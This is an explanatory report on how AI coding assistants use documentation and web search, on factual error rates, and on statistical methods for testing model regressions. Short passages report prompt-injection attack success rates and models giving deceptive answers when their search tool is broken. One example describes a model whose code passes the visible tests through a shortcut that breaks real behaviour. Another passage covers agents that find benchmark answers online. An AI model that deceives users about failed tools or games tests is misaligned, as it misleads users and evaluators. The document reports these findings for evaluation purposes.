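The search often misses the right passage. In Misra and colleagues' experiment, it found only about half of the relevant documents, and more than half of what it returned was irrelevant. A programmer's request may share hardly any words with the page that would help, because the request describes a goal, such as smoothing a chart, while the page describes a parameter called `bw_adjust`. Wang, Asai and colleagues scored ten search methods from 0 to 100 on how high they ranked the right documents. Word matching scored almost 100 at finding solutions to basic problems but only 5 to 7 at finding library documentation, where none of the ten methods scored above 38.

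The search can also return the right page for the wrong version. Pages for two versions of a function use nearly the same words, so they get nearly the same score. Defaulting to the newest page isn't safe, because a company may still run a version from three years ago. The fix is to check which version the project has installed and remove pages for all other versions from the index before ranking.

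Even a correct passage may not change the answer, because the model has learned from thousands of examples to call the function one way and the passage shows another. Wang, Wu and colleagues think this kind of conflict is one reason the function descriptions sometimes made results worse.

A model may not look up the documentation even when it can. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and 16,444 PyTorch problems that each specified the version, and it never searched. A model that is confident in an outdated answer is unlikely to check it. Each problem only required filling in one missing call, so an agent working on a whole project might behave differently.

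*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that Claude Code used documentation in 238 of 380 real sessions, counting notes and plans the agent wrote itself. The researchers didn't see agents check their work after consulting the documentation, as human programmers often do. It's therefore worth telling an agent to look up any function it hasn't seen in the project.

### Running the code and reading the error

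An agent that runs the two Qiskit lines under version 2.0 finds out immediately that `execute` has gone, without any index or search. Misra and colleagues tested both remedies on the same problems. In one condition the models got documentation, and in the other they got the error message from a failed attempt and could try again. These are the shares of problems they solved:

| Model | Without help | With documentation | After seeing the error |
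|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

The error message helped every model more than the documentation did. The comparison somewhat favours the error message, because it came with a second attempt and the documentation didn't. The messages could also be unusually helpful. In the seaborn example, the error message names the two parameters to use instead of `bw`, so the model gets the relevant line of the manual along with the error. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gains may be different now.

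The same study tested three older models with a search tool, both with and without a place to run code. Running code raised the success rate in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool. With Google's search-backed Gemini as the search tool, it raised GPT-4o's success rate from 25.4% to 50.0%. Without a place to run code, GPT-4o did worse with every search tool than with no tools, although the agent software may partly explain this.

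The two remedies also work together. Rasyidi and Faiz gave models Qiskit code that worked in the version it was written for but failed in a newer one, along with the error message and notes on what had changed. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 repaired every program that had to run on version 2.0, but for version 1.3, GPT-5.4 repaired only 1% and Opus 4.7 only 12%. The researchers allowed only one attempt and again counted warnings as failures. They suspect the notes are easier to apply when the old feature has a single clear replacement.

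Some mistakes don't produce an error at all. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe a model that recommended version 41.0.3 of a library called cryptography. It installs and runs normally, but it has seven known vulnerabilities. Running code is also a dangerous way to test an unfamiliar package name, because installing a malicious package can be enough to run the attacker's code. Each kind of mistake therefore needs its own check:

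| Mistake | What happens when the code runs | Where to look it up |
|---|---|---|
| A function or parameter that no longer exists | Usually an error that names it | Documentation or source code for the installed version |
| A package that doesn't exist | Installation fails, unless someone has registered the name | The library's own website, before installing |
| A function that now behaves differently | Often nothing visible | Release notes, then a test of the result |
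| A version with a known vulnerability | Nothing visible | A vulnerability database |

A team can automate most of this. It can record exact library versions in the project, let the agent run code only in an isolated environment with those versions installed, and require a vulnerability scan and a person's approval before the agent adds a new package.

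## What web search does to factual error rates

Web search usually makes a model's factual answers more accurate, because the model no longer has to rely on what it learned in training. The benefit varies widely, as shown by tests that ran each model with and without search. Search removed more than three quarters of the errors in one OpenAI model's biographies of well-known people, but it did not measurably reduce how often Claude Opus 4.5 invented functions and packages when writing code. Search can also make answers worse if it finds bad pages and the model relies on them.

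### How a searched answer can go wrong

Answering a question with web search takes six steps, each of which can introduce an error. The process is much like looking up documentation for code, but the open web has many more unreliable pages.

1. **Decide to search.** A model that wrongly trusts its memory never looks. After the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Wired found that some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), from the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes the denial "That didn't happen".

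2. **Write the query.** A model has to know something about a subject to search for it. The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, which in AI means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" will get pages about something else.

3. **Rank the pages.** A search engine puts the pages it considers most relevant first, and those may not be the most accurate. A popular tutorial from 2022 can outrank the current release notes.

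4. **Read.** The tool may pass on only part of a page or fail to open it. A page can also contain instructions meant to hijack the model, which is called prompt injection. In tests of such attacks on coding and other tool use, OpenAI (2026) estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

5. **Answer.** The model combines the page with what it remembers, and may add details that the page doesn't contain. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, describe a model that correctly cited the paper introducing SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper in fact requires answers that don't change over time.

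6. **Cite.** The link may be invented, or may lead to a copy of the original page. A correct link can also make a wrong answer look trustworthy.

An agent can recover from some of these errors by searching again. But the model's earlier answers are part of its input on every turn, so a mistake can persist. Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation.

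### When search helps and when it hurts

A simple calculation shows how much depends on finding good pages. Let r be the share of questions for which search finds a good page. Then:

error with search = r × (error with a good page) + (1 − r) × (error with a bad page)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model is wrong 20% of the time **closed-book**, meaning from memory alone. With a good page it is wrong 3% of the time, and with a bad page 40%, because it sometimes replaces a correct answer from memory with the page's wrong one. If search finds a good page for 90% of questions and a bad page for the rest, the error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40% = 6.7%, about a third of the closed-book rate. If search finds a good page for only half of the questions, the error rate is 21.5%, slightly worse than not searching.

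The break-even point is where the two error rates are equal:

r = (error with a bad page − closed-book error) / (error with a bad page − error with a good page)

With the values above, this is (40 − 20) / (40 − 3), or about 0.54, so search helps only when it finds a good page for more than about 54% of questions.

A model with a lower closed-book error rate gains less from search. If that rate falls to 10% and the other values stay the same, search reduces errors only if it finds a good page for more than 81% of questions. However, a better model may also be better at detecting bad pages. If the original model could recognise every bad page and answer closed-book instead, its error rate on those questions would be 20% rather than 40%. Search would then never make it less accurate on average, and its overall error rate would fall to 11.5% even if search found a good page for only half of questions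 (r = 0.5).

The value of r depends on the questions. It is probably close to 1 for a question about a country's capital and much lower for one about a bug in a little-used library, so a single figure for how much search helps is of little use unless the reader knows what the testers asked.

### The same model with search on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains one of the clearest comparisons. OpenAI gave its models questions from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or about specific things such as people and places, and from FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. Another model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer and checked each one online. The charts OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* give the share of claims that were wrong:

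| Test | o3, search off | o3, search on | GPT-5-thinking, search off | GPT-5-thinking, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search lowered the error rate in every row, most of all for biographies, which are full of dates and places that a model may not have memorized. But at least on these questions, the choice of model mattered more than whether it could search. The newer model made fewer mistakes without search than the older one made with it. Human Progress' *OpenAI’s GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a repost of an article from Nature, reports that the older GPT-4o got only 1.1% of claims about objects wrong without search, compared with 5.1% for o3 with search.

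The differences of less than a point are hard to trust, because the grader makes mistakes. On a related test using real ChatGPT conversations, people agreed with OpenAI's grading model on about 75% of claims, though OpenAI thought the grader was usually right when the two disagreed. A grader that searches the web may find the same bad page as the model it is grading and accept the model's error.

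Search helps most when a question has a short answer that some web page states. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking without search answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. Fan and colleagues put its accuracy with web search at 95.1%, so at most 4.9% of its answers were wrong. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are thought to be wrong, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

Google's FACTS benchmark suggests that search also narrows the gap between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports closed-book scores of 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, a gap of 46 points. On the part of the benchmark that allows search, they scored 83.8% and 73.2%, a gap of 11 points. The two parts use different questions, so the scores don't show exactly how much search helped each model.

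OpenAI's figures for later models are harder to use. Samaa TV reported that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, which fell to 5.8% with web access. But OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the same model's rate with browsing below 1% in each of five areas, including law and finance. The two figures probably measure different things. *Introducing GPT-5.2* notes that the share of claims that are wrong is far lower than the share of answers containing an error, because most answers make many claims.

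In two 2026 comparisons, newer OpenAI models made fewer factual errors than older ones, but neither comparison included the same model with search off, so they don't isolate the effect of search. *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August update that reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

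*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that Astra's headline hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2% by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the test, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the variation could be chance.

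### Harder questions, including code

The best independent comparison is HalluHard, from Fan and colleagues. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and a judging program fetches the source and checks whether it supports the claim.

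Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looks for packages, versions, functions and parameters that don't exist. One of these is enough to fail the whole reply. These are the failure rates for the two models that the researchers tested both ways:

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | GPT-5.2-thinking, search on | Opus 4.5, search off | Opus 4.5, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
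| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |

The error rates are high because the questions are hard and a true claim fails the test if the cited source doesn't support it. This rule also makes search appear to improve accuracy more than it does, because a model without search has to cite sources from memory.

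In coding, search halved the failure rate for GPT-5.2-thinking, from about 193 of its 600 replies to about 95. Opus 4.5 failed about 20 more replies with search than without, which could easily be chance. The small rise for GPT-5.2-thinking in law could be chance too. The coding results are good evidence that search can reduce this kind of error, but it doesn't do so for every model. Both models date from late 2025, and neither result is much evidence about an agent that can run its code and find out that a function doesn't exist.

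On the research questions, web search cut GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of wrong or invented references from 28.1% to 6.4% and Opus 4.5's from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's attributed something to a source that didn't support it. One reason is that many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A user who checks only that a link works will miss most of these unsupported claims.

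### Wrong answers and missing answers

A model can also decline to answer or respond that it doesn't know, which researchers call **abstention**. A coding tool that invents a setting may waste a user's afternoon, while one that reports it can't find the setting wastes only a few minutes. An accuracy score treats both responses as equally bad, so it rewards guessing.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates this with two small models on SimpleQA, both closed-book:

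| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini gets a slightly larger share of questions right than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Some tests penalize wrong answers by subtracting their share from the share of right answers, which gives o4-mini a score of −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini a score of −4.

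Anthropic used the same kind of score when it tested its models' factual knowledge without search, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, so it got 27% wrong and had a net score of about 33. Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. These results don't show how reliable Mythos Preview is when it can search.

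A low hallucination rate can also mislead, so anyone choosing a model needs to know its accuracy too. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a version of Gemini 4 with the lowest hallucination rate on its current knowledge test, 4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 with the highest accuracy, 79%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has one of the next lowest hallucination rates, at 8%. A model that small can't know much, so it probably gets a low rate by declining most questions.

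A model that can search has fewer reasons to decline a question, but it still has to say when a search fails. OpenAI tests this by breaking the search tool and asking models questions that need the web. In 2025, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and GPT-5-thinking 11%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 9.1%, only slightly below GPT-5.1's 9.4%. In a similar test in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Newer OpenAI models have mostly become more honest about failed searches, though these results come from the company's own tests.

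The wording of a request can also make a model less likely to abstain. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking invented answers 54% of the time, and 88.8% of the time when the instructions also required a strict format, such as only a whole number. A request for a version number should therefore allow "not found" as an answer.

Questions about obscure things seem to be riskier than questions about made-up ones. Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about made-up ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer questions about the made-up ones. The researchers suspect that a model has learned just enough about an obscure item to guess. The same could happen with a software library that few people use, and search is also less likely to find a good page about it.

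### False claims in the news

The best-known evidence that search can do harm comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. It regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims that are circulating online. For each claim, NewsGuard uses a neutral prompt, one that assumes the claim is true, and one that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025).

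NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. The share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims*. The chatbots had become more likely to answer questions about current events, and often took their answers from unreliable sites, including some that propagandists had set up.

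Separating the three outcomes makes the result less alarming:

| Outcome | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |

Good answers became more common too. If nothing else had changed, answering the 31% of prompts that chatbots used to decline would have raised the share of false answers by 17 percentage points and good answers by 14. The rate of false claims among answered prompts also rose, from 26% to 35%. This may be because the prompts chatbots used to decline were the hardest, or because the sources they found were bad.

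NewsGuard didn't test the same models with search off, so it can't show how much of the rise search caused. Each edition also uses new claims, and with only ten, a few especially convincing ones can raise every chatbot's rate. In June 2025 the rate was 28.49%, which NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* linked to a surge of breaking news, including the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran. Each chatbot's rate is based on about 30 answers. The Decoder gives rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, which would be three and five answers.

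NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) put the rate lower, at more than 28% for 11 chatbots, but that was still well above the 18% of August 2024. The latest edition, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), came out in June, but its public page doesn't give an overall rate.

Chatbots did surprisingly well in a newer test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Reporters and NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. NPR suggested more caution about the AI summaries that some search engines show above their results. The questions covered state propaganda rather than false claims in general, so the result doesn't mean NewsGuard's rate has fallen to match. It does show that current chatbots can search the web without repeating everything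 they find.

New false claims are hard for search because they often spread before anyone has checked them. In the calculation above, r is low at first and rises as news organisations and fact-checkers publish corrections. The same chatbot could therefore fail on the first day of a story and succeed a week later.

### News summaries and citations

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested AI assistants with ordinary news questions, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", rather than false claims. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, DW reported.

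AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems were more common (31%) than major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information (20%), so the 45% figure does not mean that nearly half the answers were false. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

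The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, eight months earlier. The two studies' overall results aren't comparable because the first involved only one broadcaster. The BBC's own results are a fairer comparison, and Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. No later round seems to have appeared, so the study provides little evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

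In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify and cite news articles, using ten from each of 20 publishers. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time and rarely expressed uncertainty. The paid chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones, according to the findings that beSpacific quotes. Some tools gave fabricated links or cited copies of an article on other sites, and a licensing deal with a publisher didn't guarantee a correct citation.

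The original report, CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, measured how well tools trace an article to its source, which is much narrower than factual accuracy. A tool can summarise a story correctly but still link to the wrong copy. The test covered products that are now several generations old, such as Grok-2 Search, and nobody seems to have repeated it.

### How far the news results apply to technical questions

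The percentages from news tests shouldn't be applied to programming. NewsGuard chooses topics on which false information is spreading, and two thirds of its prompts are leading or malicious. Most software libraries have an official website, and few people have a reason to publish false programming advice. Programmers can also test many answers by running the code, an option news readers don't have.

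The kinds of mistake do carry over to coding. A programmer can unintentionally ask a leading question, such as why `pandas.read_jsonl` fails on a particular file. The function doesn't exist in pandas, a Python library for handling data, so a good answer has to correct the premise. A search for the error may find a forum post with the same misunderstanding.

Some technical questions resemble breaking news. On the day a library is released, there may be no good page about a new bug, and the first posts may be guesses. Attackers can also plant pages, such as instructions for installing a malicious package. For these questions, a confident answer based on search results may be worse than a response that the search found nothing reliable.

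HalluHard is better evidence for programming than any of the news tests because it tests coding directly. Its mixed results suggest that search is worth leaving on for questions about current versions, features and prices, where the model's training data is likely to be out of date. Search may help little with well-established functions.

### When a product gains search but its model doesn't improve

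A product can become much more accurate because its vendor turned on search. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o Search Preview, a version of GPT-4o made for searching, reached 90% on SimpleQA, while OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o without the web is 44%. Most of the extra correct answers came from web pages, but someone who tested the product before and after it gained search might conclude that the model itself had improved that much.

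Changes to the model and to search often happen together, but OpenAI's biography test separates their effects. The error rate was 24.2% for o3 without search and 1.0% for GPT-5-thinking with search. Changing only the model reduced the rate to 3.7%, and turning on search for o3 reduced it to 5.7%. Either change alone was enough for most of the improvement, which a comparison of only the first and last combinations would not show.

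The same confusion can make a model seem to have declined. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT searches by default but many API requests don't. A company that moves from ChatGPT to its own tool, or an administrator who switches search off, may see more errors from the same model.

### When search finds the answers to the test

Many benchmarks and their answers are online, so a model that searches during a test may find them. Unlike contamination in training, this can happen even if the model has never seen the benchmark before. In a coding test based on an old GitHub issue, the model might find the programmer's published fix.

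*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include links that reveal the name of the benchmark or the number of the question. The agent may then look for the benchmark instead of researching the question.
- **Question context:** a page contains material about the test question that narrows down where to look.
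- **Explicit answer:** a page contains both the question and the correct answer, so the agent only has to copy it.

Leaked answers inflate a model's score only when search is on, so they exaggerate the benefit of searching. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right from memory and 75 with search. If it got 5 of the extra 15 only by finding the answer key, the real gain is 10 points.

Testers try to prevent this by blocking websites known to contain the answers. OpenAI did so when it ran a biology benchmark with browsing, and it used a second model to look for suspicious searches. But blocklists can miss copies of those answers. After publishing scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information online, Anthropic improved its detection software and found cases that its earlier checks had missed.

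The corrections were small. Anthropic marked three answers wrong in its single-agent test, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a test using several agents, it found 11 suspicious answers, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, so they hadn't needed the leak for most of those questions. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The leaks Anthropic could detect evidently explain little of Opus 4.6's result, but leaks could matter more on a benchmark whose answers are easier to find.

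Even when a search is clean, a high score can overstate how well a model searches. The subtitle of *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises the question of whether search agents are "Just Verifying What They Already Know". If a model remembers an answer from training and searches only to confirm it, its score reflects its memory more than its searching. Testing the model on the same questions without search first shows which answers it already knew, and its results on the remaining questions better measure what search adds.

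## Running your own comparison over time

Public benchmarks don't measure how well a tool handles a team's own code, and many contain faulty tasks. A private test can measure this, but it needs many tasks to detect a small change. Even in an efficient design, detecting a fall in the success rate from 70% to 67% takes about 870 tasks. With ten prompts, a team can detect only a very large change.

### The question, the tasks and the graders

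A comparison should start with a written question that includes the smallest change that would matter. To answer "Does the new snapshot fix fewer of our bugs than the old one, by 3 points or more?", both snapshots must run in the same harness. "Has Claude Code got worse since March?" requires the harness that Anthropic supplied on each date, because changes to the harness are part of the question.

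Writing the question first also guards against false alarms. If you test 20 kinds of task separately at the usual 5% significance level, you should expect about one to show a significant change even if nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, adjusts its results for the number of comparisons.

The next step is to collect tasks from finished work, where a good solution already exists. The programmer ezyang (2025) builds a personal benchmark from tasks that a model failed at the first attempt. This is an easy way to find hard tasks, but it biases a comparison over time. If a model fails a task that it solves half the time, and the task is added to the benchmark, the same model will solve it in half of later runs and seem to have improved. Running the old model again corrects for this, but the benchmark will still over-represent the old model's weaknesses.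 Taking every tenth finished job avoids both problems.

The tasks should stay private. According to *How we test AI models and detect drift* by AI Stupid Level, a website that retests models around the clock, vendors optimised their models for the site's tasks when those were public.

Each task then needs a grader, which should itself be tested. Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes keeping the instructions given to the model separate from an answer key that contains the original fix and hidden tests. A hidden test must fail on the old code and pass after the fix. This check rules out tests that accept everything, but not tests that reject good solutions written differently, a common fault in public benchmarks. It therefore helps to write a different correct solution and a plausible wrong one, and to check that the grader accepts the correct one and rejects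 the wrong one.

One of AI Stupid Level's tasks asks a model to stop a program from recording the same payment twice. If the model's code treats any two payments of the same amount as duplicates, it passes every visible test, but customers can no longer buy the same item twice. AI Stupid Level found this shortcut in 8 of 18 runs, and only the hidden tests caught it.

### Running and grading the tasks

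A comparison over time needs the same dated model snapshot, harness version, reasoning effort and any custom instructions in every run, all set before the first run, with automatic updates turned off. It also needs the same machines and time limits throughout. As Anthropic points out, two agents with different resources and time limits aren't taking the same test.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against trying to make results more repeatable by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Suppose a model gets one yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong, so the difference between the questions grows from 20 percentage points to 100. Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour that the test is supposed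 to measure.

It is better to run each task several times on each version, alternating between versions so that any problems with the vendor's servers affect both. In one of Miller's examples, making two attempts at each question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and making four cuts it by half. More attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds in that example, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

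Five attempts at each of 100 tasks therefore provide less information than one attempt at each of 500 tasks. Averaging the attempts at each task, so that each task counts as one data point, accounts for this. Related tasks, such as several based on the same bug, also provide less information than unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Kaplan cites Messing (2026), which found that the margins of error from typical evaluation software are 40–60% too small.

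You can check whether the test works with two extra runs. The first compares the old version with itself and should show no real difference. The second compares the old version with the same version at a much lower effort setting and should show a decline. If the second run shows no decline, the test probably can't detect a moderate one either.

A comparison over time needs a rule, set in advance, for which failed runs count. *Did They Nerf Claude?*, a public tracker of Claude's scores, had to delete 21 results because its subscription had reached a usage limit or the service had partly failed. Such interruptions shouldn't count as wrong answers, but a run should count as a failure if the agent runs out of time because it keeps repeating itself. Leaving out that run would overstate the agent's performance.

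If people grade any of the work, the team should remove the model names, shuffle the solutions and have two people grade some of the same ones to see how often they disagree. The team should also save every prompt, transcript, code change, version number and date. If a grader turns out to be wrong, the team can regrade both versions without rerunning them.

### Separating the gain from search

To separate the effect of a new model from that of search, run every task in all four combinations of the two. These results are invented:

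| | Search off | Search on | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| New model | 75% | 79% | +4 |
| Gain from the new model | +15 | +7 | |

A team that moved from the old model without search to the new one with search would gain 19 points. The separate gains, 15 from the model and 12 from search, add up to 27. The difference, 19 − 27 = −8, is the **interaction**, meaning how much the benefit of one change depends on the other. You can also calculate it by subtracting the old model's search gain from the new model's, which gives 4 − 12 = −8.

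The negative interaction here probably means that the new model and search correct some of the same mistakes, such as calls to functions that a library has renamed. A positive interaction would suggest that the new model uses search results better than the old one. For a team that already has the new model, search adds 4 points, not 12. Measuring an interaction takes about twice as many tasks as measuring a difference of the same size between two cells, because errors in all four cells affect it.

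"Search off" has to mean no internet access, since an agent with a terminal can download a page without using its search tool. Epoch AI blocks the network when it runs SWE-bench Verified and deletes the part of each project's saved history that contains the human fix. The search-on runs need that history deleted too, and they should all take place over the same few days, because nobody can freeze the web at a particular date.

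### If the vendor has withdrawn the old snapshot

If the team kept the old snapshot's outputs, it can regrade them with the current graders and compare them with the new model's outputs on the same tasks. The main risk is that the harness or the machines have changed since the old run.

The team can detect such a change by running exactly the same version of a third model at both times, ideally one with downloadable weights. Suppose the old snapshot scored 70% in March and the third model 50%. In November, the new snapshot scores 76% and the third model 54%. Since the third model's weights haven't changed, the test set-up probably added about 4 points, and the new snapshot's real gain is closer to 2 points than 6. This assumes that the set-up helped both models equally, and chance affects the third model's scores too.

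Saved results from runs with web search on are harder to reuse because the old model searched an older version of the web, so results from runs with search off are the safer comparison.

A team with no saved outputs can check whether another cloud service still offers the snapshot. If none does, the team can't measure the change and should start a new baseline. When a vendor announces a withdrawal date, it is worth running the whole test one last time.

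### How many tasks are enough

Suppose the old version solves 70% of tasks and the new one 67%. The test should have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that size, which is its **power**, and only a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, which is its **significance level**. If each version gets its own set of tasks, the number needed for each is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

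Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives 7.85 × (0.2100 + 0.2211) / 0.0009, or about 3,760 tasks for each version.

The number is so large partly because one set of tasks may happen to be easier than the other. Giving both versions the same tasks removes that problem. The number needed then depends on d, the share of tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't, and on δ, the fall to be detected:

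n = [z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²)]² / δ²

If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks (d = 0.10) and their scores differ by 3 points (δ = 0.03), the test needs about 870 tasks. Miller gets a similar figure, 969 questions, for the same difference under slightly different assumptions.

**McNemar's test**, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is the standard way to analyse such paired results. It ignores tasks that both versions solve or both fail. Call the number that only the old version solves b, and the number that only the new version solves c. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss and b and c should be close. The test statistic is:

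(b − c)² / (b + c)

Let b be the number of tasks only the older version solved, and c the number only the newer version solved. If nothing has changed, the statistic (b − c)² / (b + c) exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose the versions disagree on 87 of 870 tasks. If b = 57 and c = 30, the statistic is 27² / 87 = 8.4, which is good evidence of a decline. If b = 48 and c = 39, it is 0.9, and the difference could easily be chance.

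The 10% figure for disagreement may be too low for coding agents. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task in a quarter of the set, two runs of the same version will disagree on about 12.5% of all tasks. At 20% disagreement, the test needs about 1,740 tasks. Making several attempts at each task reduces this problem. In another of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one attempt to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. With several attempts, the appropriate test is a paired comparison of each task's average scores instead of McNemar's test.

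Dropping tasks whose results never change also saves money. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran a small Llama model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers. On 5,604 of them, it was either right every time or wrong every time. The remaining questions included 86–89% of the answers that changed between right and wrong in two later comparisons. The score on this smaller set shows whether the model has changed, but not how often it succeeds overall.

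Few tests are as large as these calculations require. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three test sets, with 132, 66 and 124 tasks, and three attempts at each task. These may be enough to rank models that differ widely, but they are too small to reliably detect a 3-point change at 10% disagreement.

### What a few prompts can show

Small samples need the exact form of McNemar's test. With one attempt per task, this test can't give a significant result at the 5% level unless the two versions disagree on at least six tasks. If the versions were equally good, five disagreements would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time, and six would about 3% of the time. Someone who tries the same ten prompts on two versions would therefore need to see the new version fail at least six that the old one solved to find a significant decline, or at least eight if it also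 solves one that the old one failed.

For the same reason, a bad session is weak evidence of decline. If a tool succeeds 70% of the time, about 16% of five-prompt sessions will have at least three failures. If its success rate falls to 67%, that share rises to about 20%, so a bad session is almost as likely before the decline as after it.

A handful of prompts can still expose a drastic change in one behaviour, as Twiss's missing-column test did.

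### Answers that an update breaks

An update can make a tool worse at some tasks without changing its average score. Suppose two versions each solve 70 of 100 tasks. If 65 of those are the same tasks, the update has broken five and fixed five others. A company that relies on the tool for one of the five broken tasks is worse off.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon found this on a much larger scale in tests of compressed versions of a small Llama model. Compression stores some of a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Some users suspect vendors of secretly compressing their models.

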